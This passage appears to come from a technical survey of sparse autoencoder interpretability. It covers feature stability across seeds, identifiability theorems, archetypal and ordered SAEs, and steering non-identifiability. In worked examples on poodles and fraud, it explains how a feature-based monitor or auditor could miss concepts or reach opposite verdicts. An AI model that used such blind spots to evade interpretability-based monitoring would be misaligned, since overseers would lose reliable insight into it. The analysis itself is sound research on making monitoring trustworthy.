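| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion tokens | Encoder and decoder matchings agree, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Web text | Encoder and decoder matchings agree, both at least 0.7 | 30% |
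| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, some pruned | 9,216 to 18,432 | 1.5 million tokens, reused | Each is the other's best decoder match, at least 0.7 | 1.1% to 3.9% |

The small dictionary probably explains much of the 93.3% match rate. With only 15 features, an SAE has to capture the largest patterns in the data, which leaves fewer alternative sets of features it could learn. The rate still varied from 80% to 100% between pairs of runs, so up to three features had no match in a given pair.

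Among large dictionaries, the effect of size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as dictionaries grew. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. Under many-to-one matching, a larger dictionary also offers more candidates for each match. Size can't explain the pruning study's low rates, because its dictionaries were about as large as the GPT-2 dictionaries.

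Training length is a more likely reason for those low rates than the one Borobia and colleagues give, which is that large dictionaries allow many equivalent solutions. Their SAEs were trained on only 1.5 million distinct tokens, repeated at least 16 times, and explained only 59% to 64% of the variance for the unpruned models.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using two-sided matching like Paulo and Belrose's. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAE, but only 2% of features matched. After 50 million, 29% did. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an even larger gap, in which reconstruction can appear to have converged after limited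 training while the decoder vectors are barely more similar than those of random dictionaries.

Another result from the pruning study suggests that its SAEs were undertrained. When Borobia and colleagues compared an SAE for the original model with one for a lightly pruned version, 50% to 80% of the features matched, far more than between two SAEs for the same model with different seeds. They interpret this as a real effect of pruning that clearly exceeds the variation between seeds.

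A simpler explanation is that the SAEs in this comparison used the same seed and stayed close to their shared starting weights. This would also fit the study's main finding, that rare features survive pruning best, because training updates the rarest features least. When one method removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features matched, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The same caution applies to other collections of SAEs, such as Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in that collection used the same seed.

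Longer training does not remove all disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

The share of features that count as matched between runs can depend heavily on the matching rule. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition. One-to-one and many-to-one matching gave similar results in the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments, so the requirement that encoder vectors also agree may be the more important part of the stricter rule.

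The measured overlap also depends on which features a study counts. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and added a penalty on large weights. The share of strictly matched features rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the second figure excludes dead features, and the penalty had left about 90% of the dictionary dead. The number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to about 600.

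**The threshold** matters less when similarities form two well-separated clusters, as they did for Paulo and Belrose, because few features lie near the cutoff. All the studies in the table use 0.7, so their results don't differ because of different thresholds, although 0.7 may be a stricter test for some models than for others. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold reduced stability for every type of SAE but didn't change their ranking.

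No study has varied all of these factors together, so their exact contributions are unknown. The figures of 30% and 93.3% are best read as results for particular training setups, not as estimates of how many of a model's features are real.

### What random seeds reveal about the feasible set

If two runs reach almost the same loss with different features, the data and the SAE's constraints do not determine those features, at least within that small difference in loss. For example, the five runs of the 15-feature SAE ended with losses between 0.693 and 0.695, yet two of them matched on only 12 features. If the losses differed more, the disagreement could also come from a poor local minimum or unfinished training. Paulo and Belrose attribute their results to local optima, and comparing the losses of their runs would show whether these optima are equally good.

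Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem that makes the same distinction. It says that SAEs trained on a full data set and on a random fraction of it will converge to the same features as the data grow, provided that:

- both runs have the same training objective;
- their losses on the sampled data approach the loss on the whole population;
- training finds the best solution;
- all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

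The last condition is identifiability, and no amount of data or training can replace it.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence about uniqueness than disagreement at equal loss, because training does not sample the feasible set evenly. Suppose that in the two-neuron example every run starts with the two inputs, (7, 5) and (5, 7), as its features. These already fit perfectly, so training leaves them unchanged. A hundred runs would give the same dictionary, although infinitely many others fit equally well.

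Random starts avoid this extreme case, but the starting distribution and the training algorithm still make some solutions more likely than others. A reappearance probability of 0.75 therefore measures how often this training procedure finds the feature again. It doesn't mean that the feature has a 75% chance of being real, or that it appears in 75% of the dictionaries that fit.

Retraining may also miss some solutions. If training reaches a particular solution 1% of the time, there is a 91% chance that nine independent runs all miss it, and a 38% chance that 96 runs do. More runs lower this chance, but they can't find a solution that the training procedure never reaches.

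## Why repeatable features need not be the right features

Even if retraining always gave the same dictionary, its features might not be the ones the network uses. Researchers often treat a feature that recurs across seeds as more likely to be real, but this reasoning conflates stability, identifiability and correctness. Training is stable if separate runs agree. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the method's constraints allow only one best solution, up to order and scale. It is correct if its features are the ones the network's later layers respond to.

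*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes consistent representations from consistently "correct" ones, which require extra assumptions about how the data arose. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sort claims about features into six levels. Recovering a feature's direction is one level, and showing by intervention that the feature affects behaviour in the claimed way is another. Barez and colleagues add that "true" features may not exist, in which case no dictionary could be correct in this sense.

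### Agreement without uniqueness, uniqueness without correctness

Runs that share a fixed starting point can agree perfectly, as in the earlier case where every run started from (7, 5) and (5, 7). If other researchers started every run from (1, 0) and (0, 1), which also fit the data exactly, their runs would agree just as perfectly, but on different features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose feature vectors could move only slightly from where they started. A language model predicted text about as well when its activations were replaced with these SAEs' reconstructions as when they were replaced with those of fully trained ReLU SAEs. A researcher who reused one random start could therefore get features that agree across runs and score well on benchmarks, even though their directions are largely arbitrary.

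A unique best solution can also be wrong. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers read the first as "dog" and the second as "poodle", so the network's own features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Poodles produce activations (1, 1) and other dogs produce (1, 0). We look for two features of length one that reconstruct both activation vectors exactly with the smallest L1 penalty.

For any input, the sum of the coefficients is at least the length of the activation vector, and it equals that length only if every active feature points in the same direction as the vector. The best dictionary is therefore (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, and no other does as well:

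| | Penalty on a poodle | Penalty on another dog | Features active on a poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own features | 2 | 1 | "Dog" and "poodle" |
| Best dictionary | 1.41 | 1 | "Poodle" only |

Every run that trained perfectly would find this dictionary, but a monitor that relied on its "dog" feature would miss every poodle. Removing its "poodle" feature would also erase the signal that the animal is a dog.

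### What the sparsity penalty forces

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this example reflects a general rule. Dorrell asks what conditions a dictionary must meet to be a local optimum, without assuming, as many recovery theorems do, that a true dictionary generated the data. The objective is squared error plus an L1 penalty. Features have unit length, and coefficients can take any nonnegative values, not only those an encoder can produce.

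For two features with cosine similarity c, the condition concerns feature 2's coefficients, shifted to have mean zero and then rescaled so that their lowest value is −1. In an optimal dictionary, −c must lie within the range of these rescaled coefficients on inputs where feature 1 is off.

If feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "poodle", feature 2 is off whenever feature 1 is off. The range is then the single value −1, so c must be 1 and the two features must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain two distinct features if one is active only when the other is.

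Training can avoid such pairs in two ways. It can split "dog" into a separate feature for each breed, or it can keep a "dog" feature that does not activate on breeds with their own features, as in the example above. Researchers call the second outcome absorption. Dorrell shows that if poodles have no feature of their own, the "dog" feature has to tilt towards the poodle direction, even if the network keeps the dog and poodle directions perpendicular.

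Splitting also has no natural stopping point. In a wide enough dictionary, the lowest-penalty solution gives every direction in the data its own feature, for the same reason that (1, 1)/√2 had the lowest penalty for poodles. Finding more specific features in a larger SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network itself makes those distinctions.

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, or about 14 million ordered pairs, no pair violated it on the training text. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed code, French or German text, or activations from other layers. The theory applies to the L1 objective but not to TopK, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It shows that the lack of a broad "dog" feature in an SAE trained with L1 is not evidence that the network lacks one, but it adds no information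 about what the network represents.

### Keeping features close to the data

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs to make dictionaries more stable. These SAEs require each feature to lie in the convex hull of the data, so each feature is a weighted average of observed activations. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a 1994 method that describes data as mixtures of extreme examples.

Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first used k-means to summarize them as 32,000 cluster centres. In their relaxed version, the dictionary is

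W = CA + R,

where the columns of C are the cluster centres. The entries of A are nonnegative and each of its columns sums to one, so CA contains weighted averages of the centres. R lets each feature move a short distance, at most δ, away from its average. Training adjusts A and R but leaves C fixed.

In the two-neuron example, the convex hull is the line segment from (7, 5) to (5, 7). Two features on this segment can reconstruct both inputs only if they are its endpoints, so the constraint makes the factorization unique, but it selects the same wrong dictionary as the minimum-volume rule. The constraint selects the right dictionary only if each feature has a pure input. It also does not guarantee uniqueness when the dictionary has spare features, because a third feature could lie anywhere on the segment. SAE dictionaries usually have many spare features.

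In the DINOv2 comparison described earlier, semi-NMF was much more stable than a TopK SAE but less accurate. The relaxed archetypal SAE seemed to combine the stability of the first with the accuracy of the second, with an average matched similarity of 0.927 between runs and about 89% of the variance explained. Convex NMF, which also builds its features from data points, was about as stable, at 0.933, but explained only 55% of the variance. Fel and colleagues left out plain NMF because it needs nonnegative activations.

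Fel and colleagues also tested correctness more directly. The last layer of an image classifier has a vector of weights for each class, which the network uses to score that class. For each of these vectors, they found the most similar feature in the dictionary. With about 32,000 features, the average similarity ranged across three networks from 0.17 to 0.31 for TopK SAEs and from 0.50 to 0.62 for archetypal SAEs with the loosest constraint. With only 512 features, the same type of archetypal SAE scored 0.12 on one of the networks, lower than the 0.17 for TopK.

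A second test used collages of four objects to measure how accurately single features could detect each object. Accuracy was about 95% for archetypal SAEs, 82% for TopK SAEs and 83% for semi-NMF. These tests are better evidence of correctness than stability is, although an object in a collage is not necessarily a feature that the network uses.

### Where the stability came from

Brzozowski and Chung point out that the archetypal SAEs in this comparison all started with the same dictionary, in which each feature was a cluster centre. The seeds changed the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data. For the ordinary SAEs, the seeds also changed the random starting features.

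After subtracting the average activation, they trained four versions to separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. Distance here is one minus the average matched similarity, so lower values mean closer agreement between runs.

| | DINOv2: distance between runs | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: distance between runs | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
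| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal SAE without the constraint | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| TopK SAE started from cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The last two rows are identical because removing the constraint turns the archetypal SAE into a TopK SAE that starts from the cluster centres. This version was more stable than the full archetypal SAE and reconstructed the activations better. The shared starting point was therefore enough to produce the stability, and adding the constraint reduced it.

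Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia-160M and tracked the average distance from each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run. The distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, it fell to 0.17. They call this convergence from different starting points stabilization, and argue that only stabilization shows that the data are constraining the result. But runs can still stabilize at a wrong optimum, as they would in the poodle example.

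The similarity measure may also have inflated the original scores. As on Pythia-160M, DINOv2's cluster centres all pointed partly towards the average activation. Their average similarity was 0.298, and it fell to about zero after centring. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardizing the activations, which would have removed this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find that step in the public code. The effect would raise the scores of any method whose features stay close to the average activation, possibly including semi-NMF and convex NMF.

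The ablations used images of rabbits and one layer of a language model, with settings from the original code. Longer training or other settings might favour the constraint. The ablations measured only stability, and Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether archetypal SAEs have other benefits. K-means alone scored about 77% on the collages, so the starting centres don't by themselves explain the archetypal SAE's 95%. A TopK SAE started from the same centres would be a better comparison, but neither paper reports one for this test.

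Starting every run from the same initialization is only a rule for choosing a dictionary. Requiring features to lie inside the convex hull of the activations uses information from the activations, but it also assumes something about the network. Comparing the features with the class weights adds new information, because those weights are part of the network and were not used to learn the dictionary.

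### Putting features in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE to reconstruct activations with only its first feature, with its first two, and so on. The loss is

Σ p(ℓ) ‖X − W_ℓ H_ℓ‖²,

where W_ℓ contains the first ℓ features, H_ℓ contains their coefficients, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. Features that reduce the error most tend to come first.

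For small dictionaries with perpendicular features, ordinary reconstruction determines only the space that the features span. An earlier result shows that the ordered loss removes this ambiguity by selecting the PCA features, from largest variance to smallest. This makes the choice repeatable, but the network may not use the directions of greatest variance.

Wang and colleagues' theorem for larger dictionaries removes much less ambiguity. They assume that the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and take this to determine the features up to order and scale. Ordering then settles only which feature comes first, a harmless ambiguity that matching already handles. But as explained earlier, the spark condition alone doesn't determine an unknown dictionary.

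The theorem also states that every best solution recovers the true features, but this fails in a simple case. Suppose two equally common features of length one are 30 degrees apart, and each input contains one of them with coefficient 1. Suppose also that the loss averages the error from using only the first feature and the error from using both. With the true dictionary, the first feature alone leaves half the inputs unexplained, for an average error of 0.5, and the two together leave no error, so the loss is 0.25. If the first feature instead points halfway between the two and reconstructs every input, the error is sin² 15°, or about 0.07, whether one feature is used or both. The ordered loss is therefore lower for a blend that the network doesn't use.

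Ordering helped SAEs recover the true features in Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, which had 100 true features in 80 dimensions. The average similarity between learned and true features was 0.81 for ordered SAEs and 0.48 for ordinary ones. However, the data had a built-in order, with some features much more common than others.

On Gemma-2-2B, features appeared in a more consistent order across seeds in ordered SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs, which train on only a few nested dictionary sizes. The rank correlation for ordered SAEs was almost 0.8. Ordered SAEs were less stable on average, although their earlier features were more stable.

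In the same study, ordered SAEs trained for Pythia-70M on different text collections but with the same seed had their features in almost the same order, with a stability of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later features had barely changed from their starting values, which the SAEs shared because they used the same seed.

### Identifiability theorems for sparse autoencoders

Stable features don't guarantee stable coefficients. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* by constructing a dictionary that always allows a second encoder. The second encoder is just as accurate and uses just as few features, but activates different features on some inputs.

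Suppose a dictionary has the features (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and two can be active at once. The activation vector (3, 3) is 3 times the first plus 3 times the second, but also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Two runs could therefore learn the same four features and still decompose this input differently.

The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. In the proof, all the features lie in a space with no more dimensions than there are active features, which is unlikely in a trained SAE. Still, coefficients were much less stable than features in practice. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched features had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the features active on an input in either of two runs were active in both.

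Their positive theorem concerns two SAEs that both reconstruct every input accurately. It concludes that the features and coefficients nearly match, up to order and sign, and that the differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The main conditions are:

- **Nearly perpendicular features.** For any two inputs, the features active on either one must be close enough to perpendicular that combining them roughly preserves the length of the coefficient vector.
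- **Varied combinations.** For every feature, some two inputs must share that feature and no other. For every pair of features, some two inputs must contain one each and have no active features in common.
- **Varied coefficients.** Inputs with the same active features must have coefficients that vary in every direction.

After the paper was accepted, the researchers formalized the core of the argument with help from GPT-6 Astra in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They found that their original third condition was too weak and strengthened it.

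Hierarchical features violate the second condition. If the "dog" feature is active on every poodle, no two inputs share only the "poodle" feature. Hierarchical features also prevented uniqueness in plain NMF and optimality in Dorrell's analysis. None of these results therefore supports a dictionary that contains both features in this form.

The theorem also requires very accurate reconstruction. With 40 active features, the error must be below roughly 1% of the activation's length on every input, even with the most favourable values for the other constants. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 38%, so the theorem doesn't explain how stable their trained SAEs were.

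Their changes to the SAE had mixed effects on Pythia-160M:

| | Squared error | Similarity of matched features | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Penalty for features far from perpendicular added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| More powerful encoder also added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative coefficients improved stability the most. The final version reconstructed activations best but was the least stable. The researchers attribute this instability mainly to training difficulties. The same version was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data when the true features pointed in independent random directions.

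Allowing negative coefficients and penalizing features that are far from perpendicular are both rules for choosing among possible feature dictionaries. If a network represents related concepts with similar directions, the penalty could push the learned features away from the correct ones. Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim that an SAE meeting their conditions recovers the true features.

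The theorem could support the claim that a trained SAE has found the network's own features if those features and their coefficients also met all its conditions. We could then treat them as the second SAE, and any trained SAE that met the conditions would have to match them closely. A researcher can measure whether the features in a trained dictionary are nearly perpendicular, but can't check this for the network's own features because they are unknown.

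## Which claims about features survive a change of dictionary

The case against trusting a feature from a single dictionary has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many dictionaries fit the activations equally well.
2. The study's claim is true of some of these dictionaries and false of others.
3. Nothing other than fit favours one of them.
4. So the study has not supported its claim.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but any of them can fail.

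Plain semi-NMF is the only case where different dictionaries are certain to fit the data equally well. Plain NMF has a unique solution for some data, and disagreement between SAE runs shows a tie in fit only if their losses are nearly equal. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together, however good the training.

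### Reliability depends on the claim

We call a claim reliable if it is true of every dictionary in the feasible set. In the two-neuron example, the claim that feature 1 weights neuron 1 more heavily than neuron 2 is reliable, because neuron 1's share is at least 7/12 in every solution. The claim that feature 1 involves neuron 2 at all is not reliable, because neuron 1's share is 1 in some solutions.

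The ring of six neurons with α = 0.5 allows a complete audit, because exactly two NMF dictionaries with three features fit it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network recognizes fraud, and the six inputs are the documents below. The original dictionary (A) and the alternative (B) give them these coefficients:

| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal email | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
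| Phishing email | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Forged invoice | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Genuine invoice | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Bank statement | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Personal letter | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Judging by their top inputs, A's features are "fraud", "personal messages" and "genuine financial records", while B's are "paper mail", "invoices" and "email". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, use two features per input, and have coefficients that sum to 1.5 on every input. Their features also have the same lengths and span the same volume, so neither an L1 penalty nor the minimum-volume rule distinguishes them.

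An auditor using dictionary A would report a fraud feature that picks out both fraudulent documents. An auditor using B would report that there is none, because no B feature is more active on both of those documents than on all the others. B1 is inactive on only those two documents, but an auditor who labels features by their top inputs would overlook this. Both auditors might miss the disagreement even if they ran a stability check, because one-to-one matching pairs every A feature with a B feature at a cosine similarity of 0.8, above the usual threshold of 0.7.

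| Claim | With dictionary A | With dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Three features reconstruct the activations exactly | True | True |
| The features span this three-dimensional space | True | True |
| One feature points in the direction of A1 | True | False |
| One feature has the label "fraud" | True | False |
| The phishing email and the forged invoice have the same strongest feature | True | False |
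| Adding the vector A1 to the activations makes the output mention fraud | Same answer | Same answer |
| No feature is more active on both fraudulent documents than on all the others | False | True |

Claims about reconstruction are reliable by definition, because the feasible set contains only dictionaries that fit. Since all of them fit, reconstruction can't be used to tell which features are present. Claims about subspaces are often reliable too, though the always-on neuron was a counterexample. For SAEs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that subspaces recur even where individual features don't.

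A feature's direction and its label can fail separately, as they did in the semi-NMF replacement. A researcher who has shown that a label is stable still has to check the direction before steering with it.

Whether a feature is active on a particular input can be less certain than its label. In the two-neuron example, (7, 5) is feature 1's top input in every solution, but the feature is active on (5, 7) in only some of them. This matters for monitoring, which depends on whether features are active on individual inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* warns that retraining can change coefficients enough to affect such uses.

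### Removing the same feature from two dictionaries

The effect of steering a network by adding a fixed vector depends on the network, not on which dictionary suggested the vector. But a claim about the effect of editing "the fraud feature" also assumes that another dictionary's version of the feature would have the same effect.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer, separately removed that of its one-to-one match in a sparse autoencoder trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared size of the difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

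Across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random feature vectors or when Li shuffled the matches. So retraining often, but not reliably, produces a feature with nearly the same effect.

Li also derives a formula for the same error at the edited layer,

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, ρ is the cosine similarity of their coefficients across inputs, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. Two features with identical vectors, equally large coefficients and ρ = 0.8 have an error of 0.4, so they fail. If c is only 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even with the most favourable coefficients. The usual matching threshold is therefore too loose for claims about interventions. The fraud feature A1 and its possible match B2 have an error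 of 0.72.

A rule based on this formula wrongly predicted the result at the output for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting on the first test images. Li added the rule after seeing the main results, but it also did better than a rule based on vectors alone when tested on a second sample of features.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a similar audit of a physics network, with four independently trained dictionaries. The researchers grouped features by role instead of matching their vectors. The main role of interest passed every control test in three of the four dictionaries. A second role passed all the available tests only in the reference dictionary, and one dictionary had no candidate for it. If the researchers had used only the reference dictionary, both roles would have looked equally well supported.

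### Claims that a feature is missing

The claim that a concept has no feature is the hardest to support, because a single dictionary with such a feature refutes it. Paulo and Belrose found some clearly described features in one run that had no counterpart in another. An auditor with only the second run could wrongly conclude that the network lacked those concepts.

In *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated set of satirical song lyrics about interpretability, Potts (2026) asks whether the concepts an SAE misses are in the network. Potts notes that the only way to find out with SAEs is to change the setup and retrain, which takes a lot of compute.

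Training a supervised classifier on the activations is a more direct test. In the fraud example, it would succeed whichever dictionary the auditor had. Even B contains the information, because the coefficients of "invoices" and "email" add up to 1.5 on both fraudulent documents and to at most 1 on the others. The classifier might pick up information that the network never uses, so success would not show that the network acts on it. Failure wouldn't prove that the concept is absent, because a simple classifier can miss a concept that later layers compute from several features.

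Showing that a particular vector tracks fraud is easier, because the auditor can test the vector on new documents and the result doesn't depend on which dictionary the vector came from.

### Evidence from outside the activations

The third premise, that fit is the only basis for choosing a dictionary, ignores the rest of the network. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that researchers need information from it. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use.

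One of its examples is a layer of ten neurons whose outputs the network combines to approximate x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space affects the result. The output weights determine that direction, so decomposing the activations alone would probably not find it. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, another forum post, gives a general reason to expect such mismatches. SAEs are trained to compress activations, which is not what language models are trained to do.

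In another of the Apollo post's examples, a network represents blue and red squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. The features that match this computation are "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active per input. An SAE with four features would learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because then only one is active per input.

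In the LessWrong discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader objected that a researcher could tell from the activations alone that the space splits into colour and shape. The reply was that the network need not use structure just because it is present, though the post's argument was admittedly "not a knockdown argument".

Another defence, that the combined features do little harm, is reasonable if the aim is to find out which concepts a network represents. A researcher can still learn what "red" does in later layers by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". One objection is that the same reasoning would justify working with individual neurons, since every feature is a combination of those. The defence is also much weaker if the aim is to explain how the network computes something or to decide which weights to edit.

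In the fraud example, downstream weights could give a reason to prefer one dictionary. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes the coefficient of A1. Adding one unit of A1, A2 or A3 to the activations changes its input by 1, 0 or 0 respectively, while adding one unit of B1, B2 or B3 changes it by −1/3, 2/3 or 2/3. Dictionary A therefore gives the simpler account of this neuron.

But a second neuron might compute the coefficient of B2, "invoices". Its responses to A1, A2 and A3 are 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3, so B describes this neuron more simply. Neither dictionary describes both neurons simply. Putting all six features into one dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because if each feature kept its coefficients, the reconstruction would be twice as large as the activations. Downstream weights can therefore justify choosing a dictionary to explain one computation without justifying that choice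 for the whole layer.

### What successful steering shows

Suppose the auditor adds A1 to the activations and the fraud neuron's input rises by 1. Adding 1.5 times B2, the "invoices" feature, raises it by the same amount. The success of A1 therefore doesn't show that B2 would fail. If a neuron has weight vector u, adding a vector v to the activations changes its input by u·v, and many vectors v give the same value.

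A researcher can distinguish the two interventions by measuring more of the network. Since 1.5·B2 = A1 − ½·A2 + A3, steering with B2 also affects neurons that respond to "personal messages" or "genuine financial records". Checking only whether the output mentions fraud would miss these effects.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes the same argument for language models. Adding a small vector v to a layer's activations changes the output scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the scores' sensitivities to each activation. If J maps another small vector v₀ to zero, adding v + v₀ has approximately the same effect as adding v.

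They then compared steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they obtained one vector by subtracting average activations on contrasting prompts and another by PCA. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet automatic classifiers gave the steered texts similar trait scores, with all differences below 0.27 standard deviations.

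These results support only the conclusion that different directions can produce similar trait scores. They don't show that the vectors had the same effect on the network. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured distances between the models' scores for the next token. Steering Qwen towards truthfulness moved these scores by 113 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. So the perpendicular vector affected the output, even though similar additions had barely changed the trait scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath also used the variation in the network's activations, rather than J itself, to estimate which directions the network ignores.

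Many explanations can also pass stricter causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per subnetwork as a circuit of logic gates.

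They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for arrangements of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test an arrangement, they changed the neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In total, 159 arrangements passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

Training similar networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. It is unclear how these counts carry over to large language models, but an explanation can pass an intervention test without being unique. Potts adds that powerful intervention methods can find apparent structure even in random networks, and recommends checking whether that structure generalizes to new cases.

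Interventions are most useful for choosing between dictionaries that predict different results. In the fraud example, the auditor could remove A1 from the phishing email and, separately, B3. Removing A1 would lower the fraud neuron's input from 1 to 0, while removing B3 would lower it to 1/3. The auditor needs both results to see that the neuron reads A1 more directly, because removing B3 alone would have looked like a success.

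### True features or useful descriptions

Some researchers think networks build their activations from one true set of features, and that better methods would find it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize this view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K out of M "atomic" features, and that sparse combinations of these features never come close to cancelling. They also assume that every group of K features occurs together with sufficiently varied coefficients.

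Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary satisfying the same non-cancellation condition can fit exactly with fewer active features per input, or with the same size M and sparsity K. A smaller dictionary can fit exactly only by using at least 2K features on some inputs. If the assumptions hold, the equal-fit premise is false for dictionaries of the right size and sparsity.

Under a second theorem, dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature still recover the most common ones, given the right sparsity and suitable data, and larger dictionaries recover more. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text embedding models, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26% to 59% of their features, while the overlap for PCA was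 usually zero and never more than 15%.

This is good evidence that many features are not accidents of dictionary size or training text. It is weaker evidence that they are the network's own features, since every SAE could be biased toward the same wrong features, as in the poodle example. The uniqueness theorem also doesn't cover strict hierarchies, because it requires that a "poodle" feature occur without "dog". Another theorem extends the recovery result to hierarchies, with an adjustment. It predicts that broad features that disappear as an SAE grows will return in still larger ones, and Peng and colleagues found cases of this.

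Leask, Bussmann and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be broken into smaller ones. To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

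Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, which had 768 features. Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on inputs where this feature was active, about twice the increase for the larger SAE. Adding features that had close counterparts usually made reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice.

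Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be broken down further by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature vectors of a large SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each vector. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

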